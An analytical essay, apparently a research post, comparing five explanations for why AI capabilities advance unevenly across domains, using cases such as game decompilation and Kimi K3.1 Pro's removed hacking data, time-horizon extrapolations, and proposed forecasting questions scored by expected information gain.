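Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build practice environments for them. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, and office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is now a major area of growth. One founder said that AI companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

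Mathematics is an exception. Its problems are cheap to produce because they need an answer key but no simulated software, yet one person said demand for them might be shrinking. A founder said that skill at them doesn't transfer as well to other work. If these claims are right, developers don't keep paying for practice just because it is easy to check.

A practice task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Copying a website for models to practice on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task. Buying a thousand tasks at the usual price and training a model on them would therefore cost $2.6 million to $4.4 million, which is a lot to spend on a skill that no customers will pay for.

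Total spending is much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors focused on coding and computer use, which makes it the largest buyer. The $1 billion figure was only a plan and may have included other subjects and Anthropic's own staff.

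Spending on human expertise is also large. Scale AI, then one of the main data contractors, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a vendor says its experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. None of these figures is broken down by subject. A forecaster can tell that developers have spent heavily on coding, but not how many times more they have spent on it than on law or biology.

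Spending also makes the other explanations harder to test separately. When developers pay for checks in a field, they also produce data there, because they reuse successful attempts from practice environments as examples for a model to imitate.

### Rebuilding the code of old video games

Publishers sell a game as machine code and usually don't release the source code, the version that programmers can read. In matching decompilation, someone writes new source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original. A computer can compare the two sets of machine code byte by byte, one function at a time, so the check is fast and leaves almost no room for dispute. Most people who do this are hobbyists who want to study a game, modify it or run it on newer machines.

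The administrator of the tracking site decomp.dev, who goes by Encounter, says that matching decompilation of a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that Encounter announced the site's closure on October 15, 2026, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work. Encounter says recent models such as GPT-6 Astra follow complex directions better and write more natural code, provided that people guide them and review the results.

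*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents for three months to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. The game was *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009), and 83% of its functions now match the original exactly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. Rebuilding a whole game is a very long task, but the game divides into functions that a computer can check separately, much as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem divided into smaller theorems.

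TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the speed of such projects partly to having an answer to check against. The hobbyists' complaints fit this explanation. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter says that many of the new releases are basic ports made by people who don't understand the code, and that these ports run on a PC but are hard to extend. Comparing bytes can't show whether anyone understands how the game works, and that understanding was the main purpose of the hobby. Other releases come from people who copied an unfinished human project and had AI complete it, so AI didn't do all of that work.

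This seems to support the verifiability explanation and count against the data and commercial-effort explanations. But the verifiability explanation is about training, and here the check helped most clearly after training, when agents could compare their code with the original and try again. It isn't publicly known whether any developer has trained a model on matching decompilation.

Few finished decompilations exist, but anyone can make training data by compiling public source code, which yields a very large supply of programs paired with their source. A developer could train a model on those pairs without using any decompiled games.

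Commercial effort on ordinary programming could also have helped indirectly. Suppose the hobbyists' success had an 80% probability under the verifiability explanation and a 20% probability under a strict commercial-effort explanation, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the programming skills that developers paid for carry over to decompilation, the probability under the commercial-effort explanation might be 70%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1. A better test would compare how well AI matches code with how well it explains why the original programmers designed the code as they did, because both tasks draw on programming skill but only matching can be checked automatically.

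### Chess and languages with few speakers

Karpathy has suggested that GPT-4 improved at chess because OpenAI added much more chess data. If he is right, this is good evidence for the data explanation, because chess was just as easy to check before, and a language model that plays well has little commercial value when free chess programs already beat every human player. But someone at OpenAI still had to decide to include the games, and GPT-4 differed from its predecessor in many other ways. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the extra games and one without.

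Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, a specialized program, became extremely strong at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Supporters of either explanation can therefore cite a chess program that succeeded by the method they emphasize. To learn from chess which method matters more for language models, someone would have to train the same model both ways.

Translation into a language with few speakers has little data and little demand, but it is a poor test of the verifiability explanation because no program can reliably tell a good translation from a bad one. Common automatic scores compare the output with a translation that a person must write first. A developer could instead have the model translate a sentence into the language and back, but the model could pass that check by leaving most of the words unchanged. The verifiability, data and commercial-effort explanations all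 forecast slow progress, so fast progress would mostly be evidence of transfer from better-documented languages.

A narrower language skill would better distinguish between the explanations. For some small languages, linguists have written programs that recognize correctly formed words, and a developer could use one to reward a model for producing the right form of a verb. That task would be checkable even though it has few examples and almost no customers.

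Scarce data can still prevent practice from starting, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, however good the check is. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its first attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), compared with 6% for a model with a 0.1% success rate. The verifiability explanation therefore depends on a model getting some initial skill from data or transfer.

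### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro gives more direct evidence of what happens when a developer removes data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing used for later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and practice environments but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

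*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four models' scores on Moonshot's own hacking test. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
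| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed, which could easily be luck. The true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 30 percentage points. The ten-task improvement between K3 and the released model is much harder to attribute to chance.

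If we take the scores at face value, the new training enabled the uncut model to solve 12 more tasks than K3, and the released model kept ten of those, or 83% of the gain (about 73% in log-odds). The part it kept must have come from something other than the material Moonshot removed, and general coding ability is the most obvious candidate. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen hacking ability rise steadily as it expanded this later training.

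These shares probably overstate how much came from coding alone. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which may have learned from security material that Moonshot couldn't remove. A filter also misses some security material, because ordinary code archives contain many fixes for security flaws. However, K3 was not highly skilled at cyberattacks to begin with. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% overall in tests by UK and US government bodies, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

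The comparison also can't separate the effects of data and verifiability, because Moonshot removed written material and checkable practice tasks together. Strict versions of both explanations would have predicted a larger fall, and so would a strict version of the commercial-effort explanation, since Moonshot was trying to make the model worse at hacking. The small fall is better evidence for transfer, at least between skills as similar as programming and finding faults in programs.

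A defender of the data explanation can reply that code is data too, and that a forecast should count some of it toward hacking. In simple form:

useful data = D + τR

D is the amount of data on the skill itself, R is the amount on related skills, and τ is the share of the related data that carries over. If a model has seen a thousand times as much general code as security material and τ is 1%, the general code contributes ten times as much useful data as the security material. Removing the security material would then reduce the useful data by only an eleventh.

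The reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, because after any success someone can choose a τ large enough to account for it. To forecast with this formula, a researcher would have to estimate τ on one set of skills, by removing data as Moonshot did, and use that estimate to predict results on another.

### Tasks that coding skill can't reach

Hobby tasks cleanly test whether commercial effort explains uneven capability only if the skills developers have paid for don't transfer to those tasks. This condition is hard to meet because a model that can code can write a program that generates thousands of answers to a checkable problem and keeps any that pass. Coding skill could therefore help with nearly every task that a computer can check, including puzzles no developer has thought about.

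Researchers could limit this by forbidding the model to run code and by using puzzles with too many possible answers to search by trial and error. They could also invent the rules, so that no recorded examples exist. Even then, if an ordinary model did badly at such a puzzle, that wouldn't refute the verifiability explanation, because no one would have trained the model on it.

Researchers would have to do the training themselves. They could take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further, and choose two skills with no commercial value. The skills should be about equally hard for people, and the model should start at about the same level in both, but a program would check one while human judges graded the other. The researchers would then spend the same amount on training each skill. Similar improvement in both would favor the commercial-effort explanation, because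 the money would have bought about the same progress with or without an automatic check. If the model improved much more at the automatically checked skill, the difficulty of checking the other would be limiting what the money could buy.

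## Which explanation makes the sharpest near-term commitments

Until someone runs that experiment, forecasts are the cheapest way to compare the five explanations. A forecast only helps if it is sharp, meaning that if it is wrong, people will find out soon and without much argument. Four questions test how sharp an explanation is:

1. How many outcomes does it rule out?
2. Does it give dates and numbers?
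3. How many domains does it cover?
4. Can anyone measure the feature it relies on before the result comes in?

A sharp forecast can be wrong. "Eleven millimeters of rain between two and three tomorrow afternoon" is very sharp but will probably be wrong, while "it will rain again someday" is safe but too vague to be useful.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The task-length explanation does best on dates and numbers. Suppose the best models' 50% time horizon was 40 hours, a working week, in November 2026. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon after t months will be

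H(t) = 40 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

This gives about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 hours, or two working years, after two. If the doubling time returned to its earlier average of seven months, the figures would be about 130 hours and 430 hours. A measurement of 130 hours in November 2027 would therefore clearly contradict the faster forecast.

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that moves the forecast by a little over four months. But if the doubling time is off by up to 10% in either direction, the two-year forecast could be anywhere from 2,700 to 6,800 hours. Growth could also level off, and although METR has seen no sign of this, it points out that the early part of a curve that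 later flattens looks like an exponential.

METR will struggle to check the longer forecasts, because it usually has four professionals complete each task, and a 4,000-hour task would take them eight working years in total. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra doubts that such lengths mean much. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well and can almost always divide a year-long one. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Its horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

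The explanation gives little basis for predicting which domain comes next. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If they all doubled every 3.6 months, a field whose horizon was a tenth as long as another's would lag it by a year, and one whose horizon was a hundredth as long would lag by two. That would be a sharp forecast for every field, but the explanation gives no reason to expect the rates to match, and the horizon of Tesla's driving software grew far more slowly than those for mathematics or code.

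### An order with few dates

The verifiability explanation gives few dates, but it predicts the order in which AI will become skilled at many kinds of work. Among the fourteen domains where the explanations' forecasts differ, it predicts fast progress in five and slow progress in nine. It therefore expects AI to reach a skilled person's level in each of the five before any of the nine, which gives 45 pairs of domains whose predicted order could turn out wrong. The task-length explanation predicts the order of only 12 pairs. This comparison somewhat favors the verifiability explanation, because several of the fourteen domains differ from another on the list mainly in how easy the work is to check.

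Wei's July 2025 prediction adds a deadline of a few years, but only for solvable problems that meet his five conditions. The word "solvable" weakens the prediction, because a problem that AI still hasn't solved in 2030 may have no solution. It can also be unclear what counts as solving a problem. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can check and measure any arrangement in moments, but that check can't show that no smaller hexagon would work. A published list of problems, with a target for each, would remove both difficulties.

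Wei gave another date in a talk to the Stanford AI Club. According to *AI in 2025*, a summary of the talk, he thought AI could automate AI research by 2027, while plumbing and hairdressing would remain "probably very hard for AI". The 2027 date doesn't follow from verifier's law, since it can take years to learn whether a research direction was good.

*Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, another summary, lists Wei's rules for where progress is fastest. They favor digital work, work that people find easy, and work with abundant data. Wei makes an exception to the data rule for tasks with a single clear measure of success, because a model can generate its own data by practicing them. This exception is sharper than most of the talk because it specifies which explanation's forecast should hold when success is easy to check but data is scarce.

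### Data, tacit knowledge and commercial effort

The data explanation ranks the two domains in each of 30 pairs. It gives no dates yet, but it could produce numerical forecasts if someone measured how quickly errors fall as data grows. For example, if ten times the data halves a robot's failure rate, and a company expects to have ten times the data within two years, it can forecast that the failure rate will halve by then.

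The tacit-knowledge explanation orders 16 pairs and mostly forecasts slow progress. Without a deadline, that forecast can't be proved wrong, because "slow" could describe any skill AI eventually learns. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids this problem in *predictions scorecard*. On January 1, 2018, he gave each of his technology predictions a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date, or both, and he has marked them right or wrong as the dates arrive. A sharp forecast in this form would be "No AI will diagnose failed experiments at the bench as well as a specialist before 2030."

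The commercial-effort explanation orders only 11 pairs, all involving the one kind of work that almost nobody pays for. Its dates come from companies' announced targets. Developers could measure its key feature more easily than those of the other explanations, by adding up their spending on each skill, but outsiders can't.

### Rescues from refutation

Supporters can rescue almost any explanation from a failed forecast by redescribing the result. *Asymmetry of Verification*, an essay from the investment firm Founder Collective, does something similar when it discusses why AI translates major languages well but struggles with Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. The obvious reason is a shortage of Tlingit text, but the essay counts this shortage as a failure of verification because there are "not enough examples to verify against". If every shortage of data is also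 a missing check, the verifiability explanation covers everything the data explanation predicts, and no result could favor one over the other.

Each explanation has its own rescue, and a measurement made beforehand could block it:

| Explanation | Rescue | Measurement that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Someone found a check after all | The cost, delay and error rate of the best available check |
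| Data | Records of related work counted too | The number of usable records, with a fixed allowance for related ones |
| Tacit knowledge | Practitioners had written it down after all | How well newcomers do with every document but no teacher |
| Task length | The long task was really many short ones | How long the task takes one person and how long it takes a large team |
| Commercial effort | Developers must have worked on it quietly | Spending on each skill, which an auditor could hold until the results are in |

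One of Cotra's colleagues suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs.

Transfer can rescue any of the five, because a supporter can always attribute an unexpected success to some related skill.

The Founder Collective essay also forecasts that AI will be bad for a long time at tasks where feedback takes months or years. AI's success at forecasting events already counts against this. A defender could reply that forecasts can be checked quickly against old news, but that reply is ad hoc unless the defender had listed beforehand which fields have usable archives.

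### Dated forecasts and what happened

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

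In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calculated that the trend implied 16 hours by the end of 2026. The measured horizon was about 40 hours in November, so that forecast was 1.3 doublings too low. Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours was 0.7 doublings too low, which was closer than her revised forecast of 100 hours, which was 1.3 doublings too high. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two lower forecasts were each off by less than five months. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, but forecasts based on task length have done fairly well on the kind of work METR measures.

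In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that such extrapolations give much longer time horizons than OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for ordinary work. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, to estimate that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

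In an addendum, Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain some of the gap and the slow growth. Even so, a forecast in hours is precise only if it specifies the set of tasks.

#### Forecasts of automated research

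Redwood Research's essay mainly examines Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. The prediction relies on none of the five explanations and leaves little room for uneven capability. The essay gives it a probability of about 6% and works backward from it to what Anthropic should expect before then. For the prediction to stay on track, AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take Anthropic's staff many months by September 2026. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Anthropic's models may do better, but probably not by that much.

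The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects something similar. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster had given even odds of such a system arriving before 2029.

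The update draws mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. Their most aggressive earlier model had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4%, which was a sharp forecast and, if METR's estimate is right, a badly wrong one. But outsiders can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

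This forecast relies on transfer more than on any of the five explanations. One of the group's methods extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, which puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. If the verifiability explanation is right, taste will lag behind coding, so the date should be later.

In fall 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also set dates, as The Information reported. He said the company expected an AI with the skill of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI met the first goal by its own measurements, but its definition of a research intern doesn't include a required success rate. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

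The March 2028 date is a target that OpenAI is paying to reach, so it depends mostly on commercial effort. OpenAI could also miss it for reasons unrelated to any of the explanations. The company paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, and a longer pause would account for a late result.

Mertens and colleagues' projection of 88% to 97% success by 2030 also relies on transfer, because it assumes similar yearly gains on all kinds of tasks. On 90-minute tasks, their trend implies about 79% success at the end of 2026 and 88% at the end of 2028. These forecasts are clear but hard to refute, because a lower result would be consistent with an upper bound and success rates can't rise much above 97%.

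### A ranking

From sharpest to vaguest, the explanations rank as follows:

| Explanation | Pairs of domains in order | Dates and numbers | Measuring its key feature beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 12 | Both, for software | Easy up to about a week, then very expensive |
| Verifiability | 45 | "The next few years" | Possible, but people rarely do it |
| Data | 30 | None yet | Partly possible, since related data is hard to count |
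| Tacit knowledge | 16 | None | Difficult |
| Commercial effort | 11 | Companies' own targets | Possible only for developers |

The task-length explanation ranks first because a single measurement in late 2027 could clearly contradict its forecast. The tacit-knowledge explanation ranks above the commercial-effort explanation because it at least identifies skills that should be hard for AI.

The best argument against putting task length first is that its most impressive number, the doubling time, doesn't follow from the explanation. AI could fail more often at longer tasks whether horizons doubled every three months or every three years. METR measured the doubling time, and supporters of the other explanations can use it too. Someone who favors verifiability can say that horizons are growing quickly because METR's tasks have automatic checks. Without the doubling time, the task-length explanation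 has only its 12 pairs and the claim that success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues could not detect that effect in about half of their occupational groups.

This argument is largely right about uneven capability, and the verifiability explanation is the best guide to which kind of work AI will master next. It ranks second for near-term commitments because its supporters seldom measure beforehand how good the available checks are, so they can nearly always say later that someone found a better one. It would rank first if they published the cost, delay and error rate of the best check in each of the fourteen domains, with a "by" or "no earlier than" date for each.

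## Questions for 2026–2028 that would tell the explanations apart

A result should raise our confidence in an explanation if the explanation made that result more likely than its rivals did. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(E | yes) = P(yes | E) × P(E) / P(yes)

Here P(E) is our confidence in explanation E before the result, and P(yes | E) is the probability of a yes if E is right. P(yes) is the average of P(yes | E) across all the explanations, weighted by P(E). The rule assumes that exactly one explanation is right, so we have to define the right explanation as the one whose factor matters most.

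Suppose someone starts by giving each explanation 20%, then learns the answer to this question:

| Explanation | Before | Probability of a yes | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 20% | 0.8 | 32% | 8% |
| Data | 20% | 0.3 | 12% | 28% |
| Tacit knowledge | 20% | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Task length | 20% | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Commercial effort | 20% | 0.4 | 16% | 24% |

The overall probability of a yes is 0.5, so a yes would raise the probability of the verifiability explanation from 20% to 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 32%. Tacit knowledge and task length would stay at 20% because a yes has probability 0.5 under each of them. A yes would favor verifiability over data by a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, while a no would favor data over verifiability by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, making it slightly stronger evidence.

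Before the answer arrives, we can calculate how much it should reduce our uncertainty on average. This is the expected information gain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Five equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2.32 bits. In the example, a yes would reduce it to 2.24 bits and a no to 2.23, for an expected gain of 0.085 bits. That is small compared with the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question. A question for which all five make the same forecast, such as whether AI will get better at coding, has an expected gain of zero.

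### How forecasters look for informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute finds informative questions by interviewing people about what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this method to study whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events before 2100 would shift their forecasts, and turned the replies into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or didn't happen. An event scores low if it will almost certainly never happen, even if it would completely change someone's mind.

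Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best interview question, regardless of when it resolves, removed about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question. The worked example above would remove 3.7%, though that figure may not be on the same scale. The study was small, and some forecasters spent a minute or less on a question.

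The interviews also take a lot of work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) automated other parts of the process, using language-model agents to write 1,499 varied questions and resolve them several months later. But clear and varied questions may still do little to distinguish between rival explanations.

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the institute, eight experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, while ten superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their medians nearly matched, at 20.5% and 18%. Imagining that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, changed the forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

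People who disagree may also have different cruxes, the questions that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI cared most about questions on alignment, while skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. But *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that a shared list of questions can miss the real disagreement, because the two sides often sort the world into different categories. This problem also affects the five explanations. For example, a supporter of the data explanation may see an archive of old court cases as examples to learn from, while a supporter of the verifiability explanation sees it as a set of answers for checking a model's work.

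### Live questions, and those that 2026 settled

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of experts and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Metaculus hosts *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on the extinction study. It includes questions about how each of four earlier events would change the risk. On another forecasting site, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* let people bet on METR's measurements. These questions are mostly about how far AI will advance or how it will affect society, and all five explanations are compatible with AI advancing a long way.

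Several questions of this kind already have answers. In late summer 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. That happened in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The proof should hardly change anyone's confidence in the five explanations, because set problems in mathematics don't distinguish between them.

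The time horizon also grew faster than many people expected. In a rough poll quoted on the betting page, ten METR staff members gave an average probability of 29% that the 50% horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. It was about 40 hours in November. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of computing. The rate was still about the same in November, but it could still slow in 2027.

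Taylor Lunt's forecasts for the end of 2027 rest on a different explanation, that language models are bad at "deep thinking", or unconsciously making new connections. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt expected no clever prose, novel jokes or important scientific breakthroughs from AI "except by accident". The mathematical proofs of 2026 count strongly against the forecast about breakthroughs, but someone could still argue that they were accidents. Lunt doesn't specify who will judge the prose and jokes.

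Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The paper found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which scores code that models write in at most five attempts without outside tools.

A program scores WeirdML, so the verifiability explanation gives no obvious reason for progress on it to lag. Epoch suggests developers haven't focused their training on that setup, which favors the commercial-effort explanation. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

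### Eight questions

As with the paired domains, a gap between two kinds of task in the same field is more informative than a single score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources from the rest, and tasks that need new ideas from those that don't. Most of the questions below compare two kinds of task or two ways of working. A question is void if its named source publishes no suitable result by the closing date.

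**1. Mathematics.** The Erdős Problems website records which of Paul Erdős's problems are open and which have a formal statement in Lean. Of the problems open on January 1, 2027, will those with a Lean statement on that date be solved at least 1.5 times as often by December 31, 2028 as those without one? The main confound is that volunteers may formalize the clearest problems first, and these may also be the easiest. AI could also write the missing Lean statements, which would shrink any difference.

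**2. Legal judgment.** Vals AI's Legal Research Bench includes questions that require a model to reconcile conflicting authorities. On December 31, 2027, will the most accurate model with a published breakdown score at least 0.3 lower in log-odds on these questions than on all questions? For example, a model that passed 70% of all questions would meet this threshold if it passed at most 63% of the reconciliation questions. Longer rubrics for the reconciliation questions could produce this gap even if no single rubric item was harder, so Vals AI should also publish the average number of items per question.

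**3. Writing.** Will expert readers prefer the writing of a model trained against rubrics to that of a copy of the same model trained to imitate good examples? The answer is yes if they choose the rubric-trained model's passages in at least 55% of blind comparisons. The answer will come from the first study that makes this comparison with at least 20 expert readers and appears in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, by December 31, 2028. The result would be misleading if the rubric were written carefully and the examples chosen carelessly, or the reverse.

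**4. Laboratory work.** In its 2025 trial, Active Site found that access to AI raised beginners' success at growing cells by about 0.6 in log-odds. Will it report a gain of at least 1.0 in its next randomized trial, published by December 31, 2028? If 55% of beginners succeed without AI, that means at least 77% would have to succeed with it. A small gain wouldn't prove that the models lack the knowledge, because beginners may use them badly or the models may refuse to help. Logs of what people asked would help researchers tell these explanations apart.

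**5. Robotics.** In XDOF's robot tests, will the best model's lead on rigid objects over soft ones be at least 0.5 log-odds larger on December 31, 2027 than GPT-6.2 Astra's was? XDOF has only 16 tasks, so one unusually hard or easy task could decide the answer. Someone should classify the tasks as rigid or soft before seeing the new results.

**6. Event forecasting.** Will the Forecasting Research Institute report by June 30, 2028 that an AI system matches superforecasters on conditional questions? A match means a Brier score no more than 0.01 worse than theirs on at least 200 questions written after January 1, 2027. The questions must be new because *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of parity based on events that had already happened. Only questions whose conditions come true can be scored, and these may be unusually easy. The superforecasters would also have to work without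 AI.

**7. Long tasks and research choices.** Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. When METR first reports a public model with a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours, about a working month, will its staff judge at least a tenth of that model's designs useful? The question closes on June 30, 2028. The horizon would reach 160 hours around the end of June 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, or in January 2028 if it doubled every seven months, the older rate. The staff's standards could rise by then. METR could check for this by having the staff also judge some of the 2026 designs and some designs by people, without telling them which are which.

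**8. Checkable tasks with little demand.** If Epoch AI repeats its analysis with results up to the closing date of December 31, 2027, will a single straight line still predict WeirdML V2 scores better than any curve that allows for acceleration? Epoch published its method, so someone else could repeat the analysis if Epoch supplied the data. Transfer is the main confound, because better general coding could speed up progress on WeirdML without anyone training for it. Scores close to the maximum could also hide an acceleration.

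The author wrote the questions in the next table and chose the probabilities, and supporters of an explanation might well choose other numbers. Each probability is the chance that the answer is yes if that explanation is right. The last column gives the expected information gain in bits from learning the answer, if each explanation starts at 20%.

| Question | Verifiability | Data | Tacit knowledge | Task length | Commercial effort | Gain |
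|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lean statements help | 70%: a computer can check attempts | 30%: both groups draw on the same literature | 40%: formal statements leave a little less to intuition | 35%: a Lean statement doesn't shorten the work | 50%: companies want solutions they can certify | 0.059 |
| 2. Legal gap remains | 70%: conflicts are hardest to check | 30%: archives cover conflicts too | 65%: lawyers learn to weigh authorities in practice | 50%: these questions may take longer | 35%: clients pay for this skill | 0.074 |
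| 3. Rubrics beat imitation | 65%: a rubric lets the model practice | 20%: good examples matter more | 20%: rubrics leave out much of what makes prose good | 45%: both models write short passages | 50%: developers pay for both methods | 0.097 |
| 4. AI helps more at the bench | 30%: results take days or weeks | 35%: laboratories record few failures | 15%: written advice can't replace technique | 65%: each step is short | 50%: developers want biology skill but restrict some of it | 0.093 |
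| 5. Rigid objects pull ahead | 60%: simulators handle them better | 40%: people can record demonstrations of both | 40%: people learn both by touch | 30%: both kinds of task are short | 25%: companies want robots that can do both | 0.044 |
| 6. AI matches superforecasters | 35%: many conditions never come true | 45%: archives hold few conditional forecasts | 40%: forecasters explain only part of their method | 75%: a forecast takes hours | 50%: spending is hard to see | 0.058 |
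| 7. AI designs useful evaluations | 20%: judging a design is slow | 35%: few rejected designs are on record | 20%: researchers learn taste from supervisors | 80%: most designs take less than a month | 65%: companies pay to automate research | 0.183 |
| 8. WeirdML doesn't accelerate | 30%: a program scores every answer | 45%: few examples resemble these tasks | 40%: the tasks are fully stated | 45%: length gives little reason to expect a difference | 75%: developers have little reason to train for it | 0.068 |

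The seventh question is the most informative because a yes is four times as likely under the task-length explanation as under the verifiability or tacit-knowledge explanation. It can't distinguish between the latter two, but the third question can, with a likelihood ratio of 3.25 after a yes.

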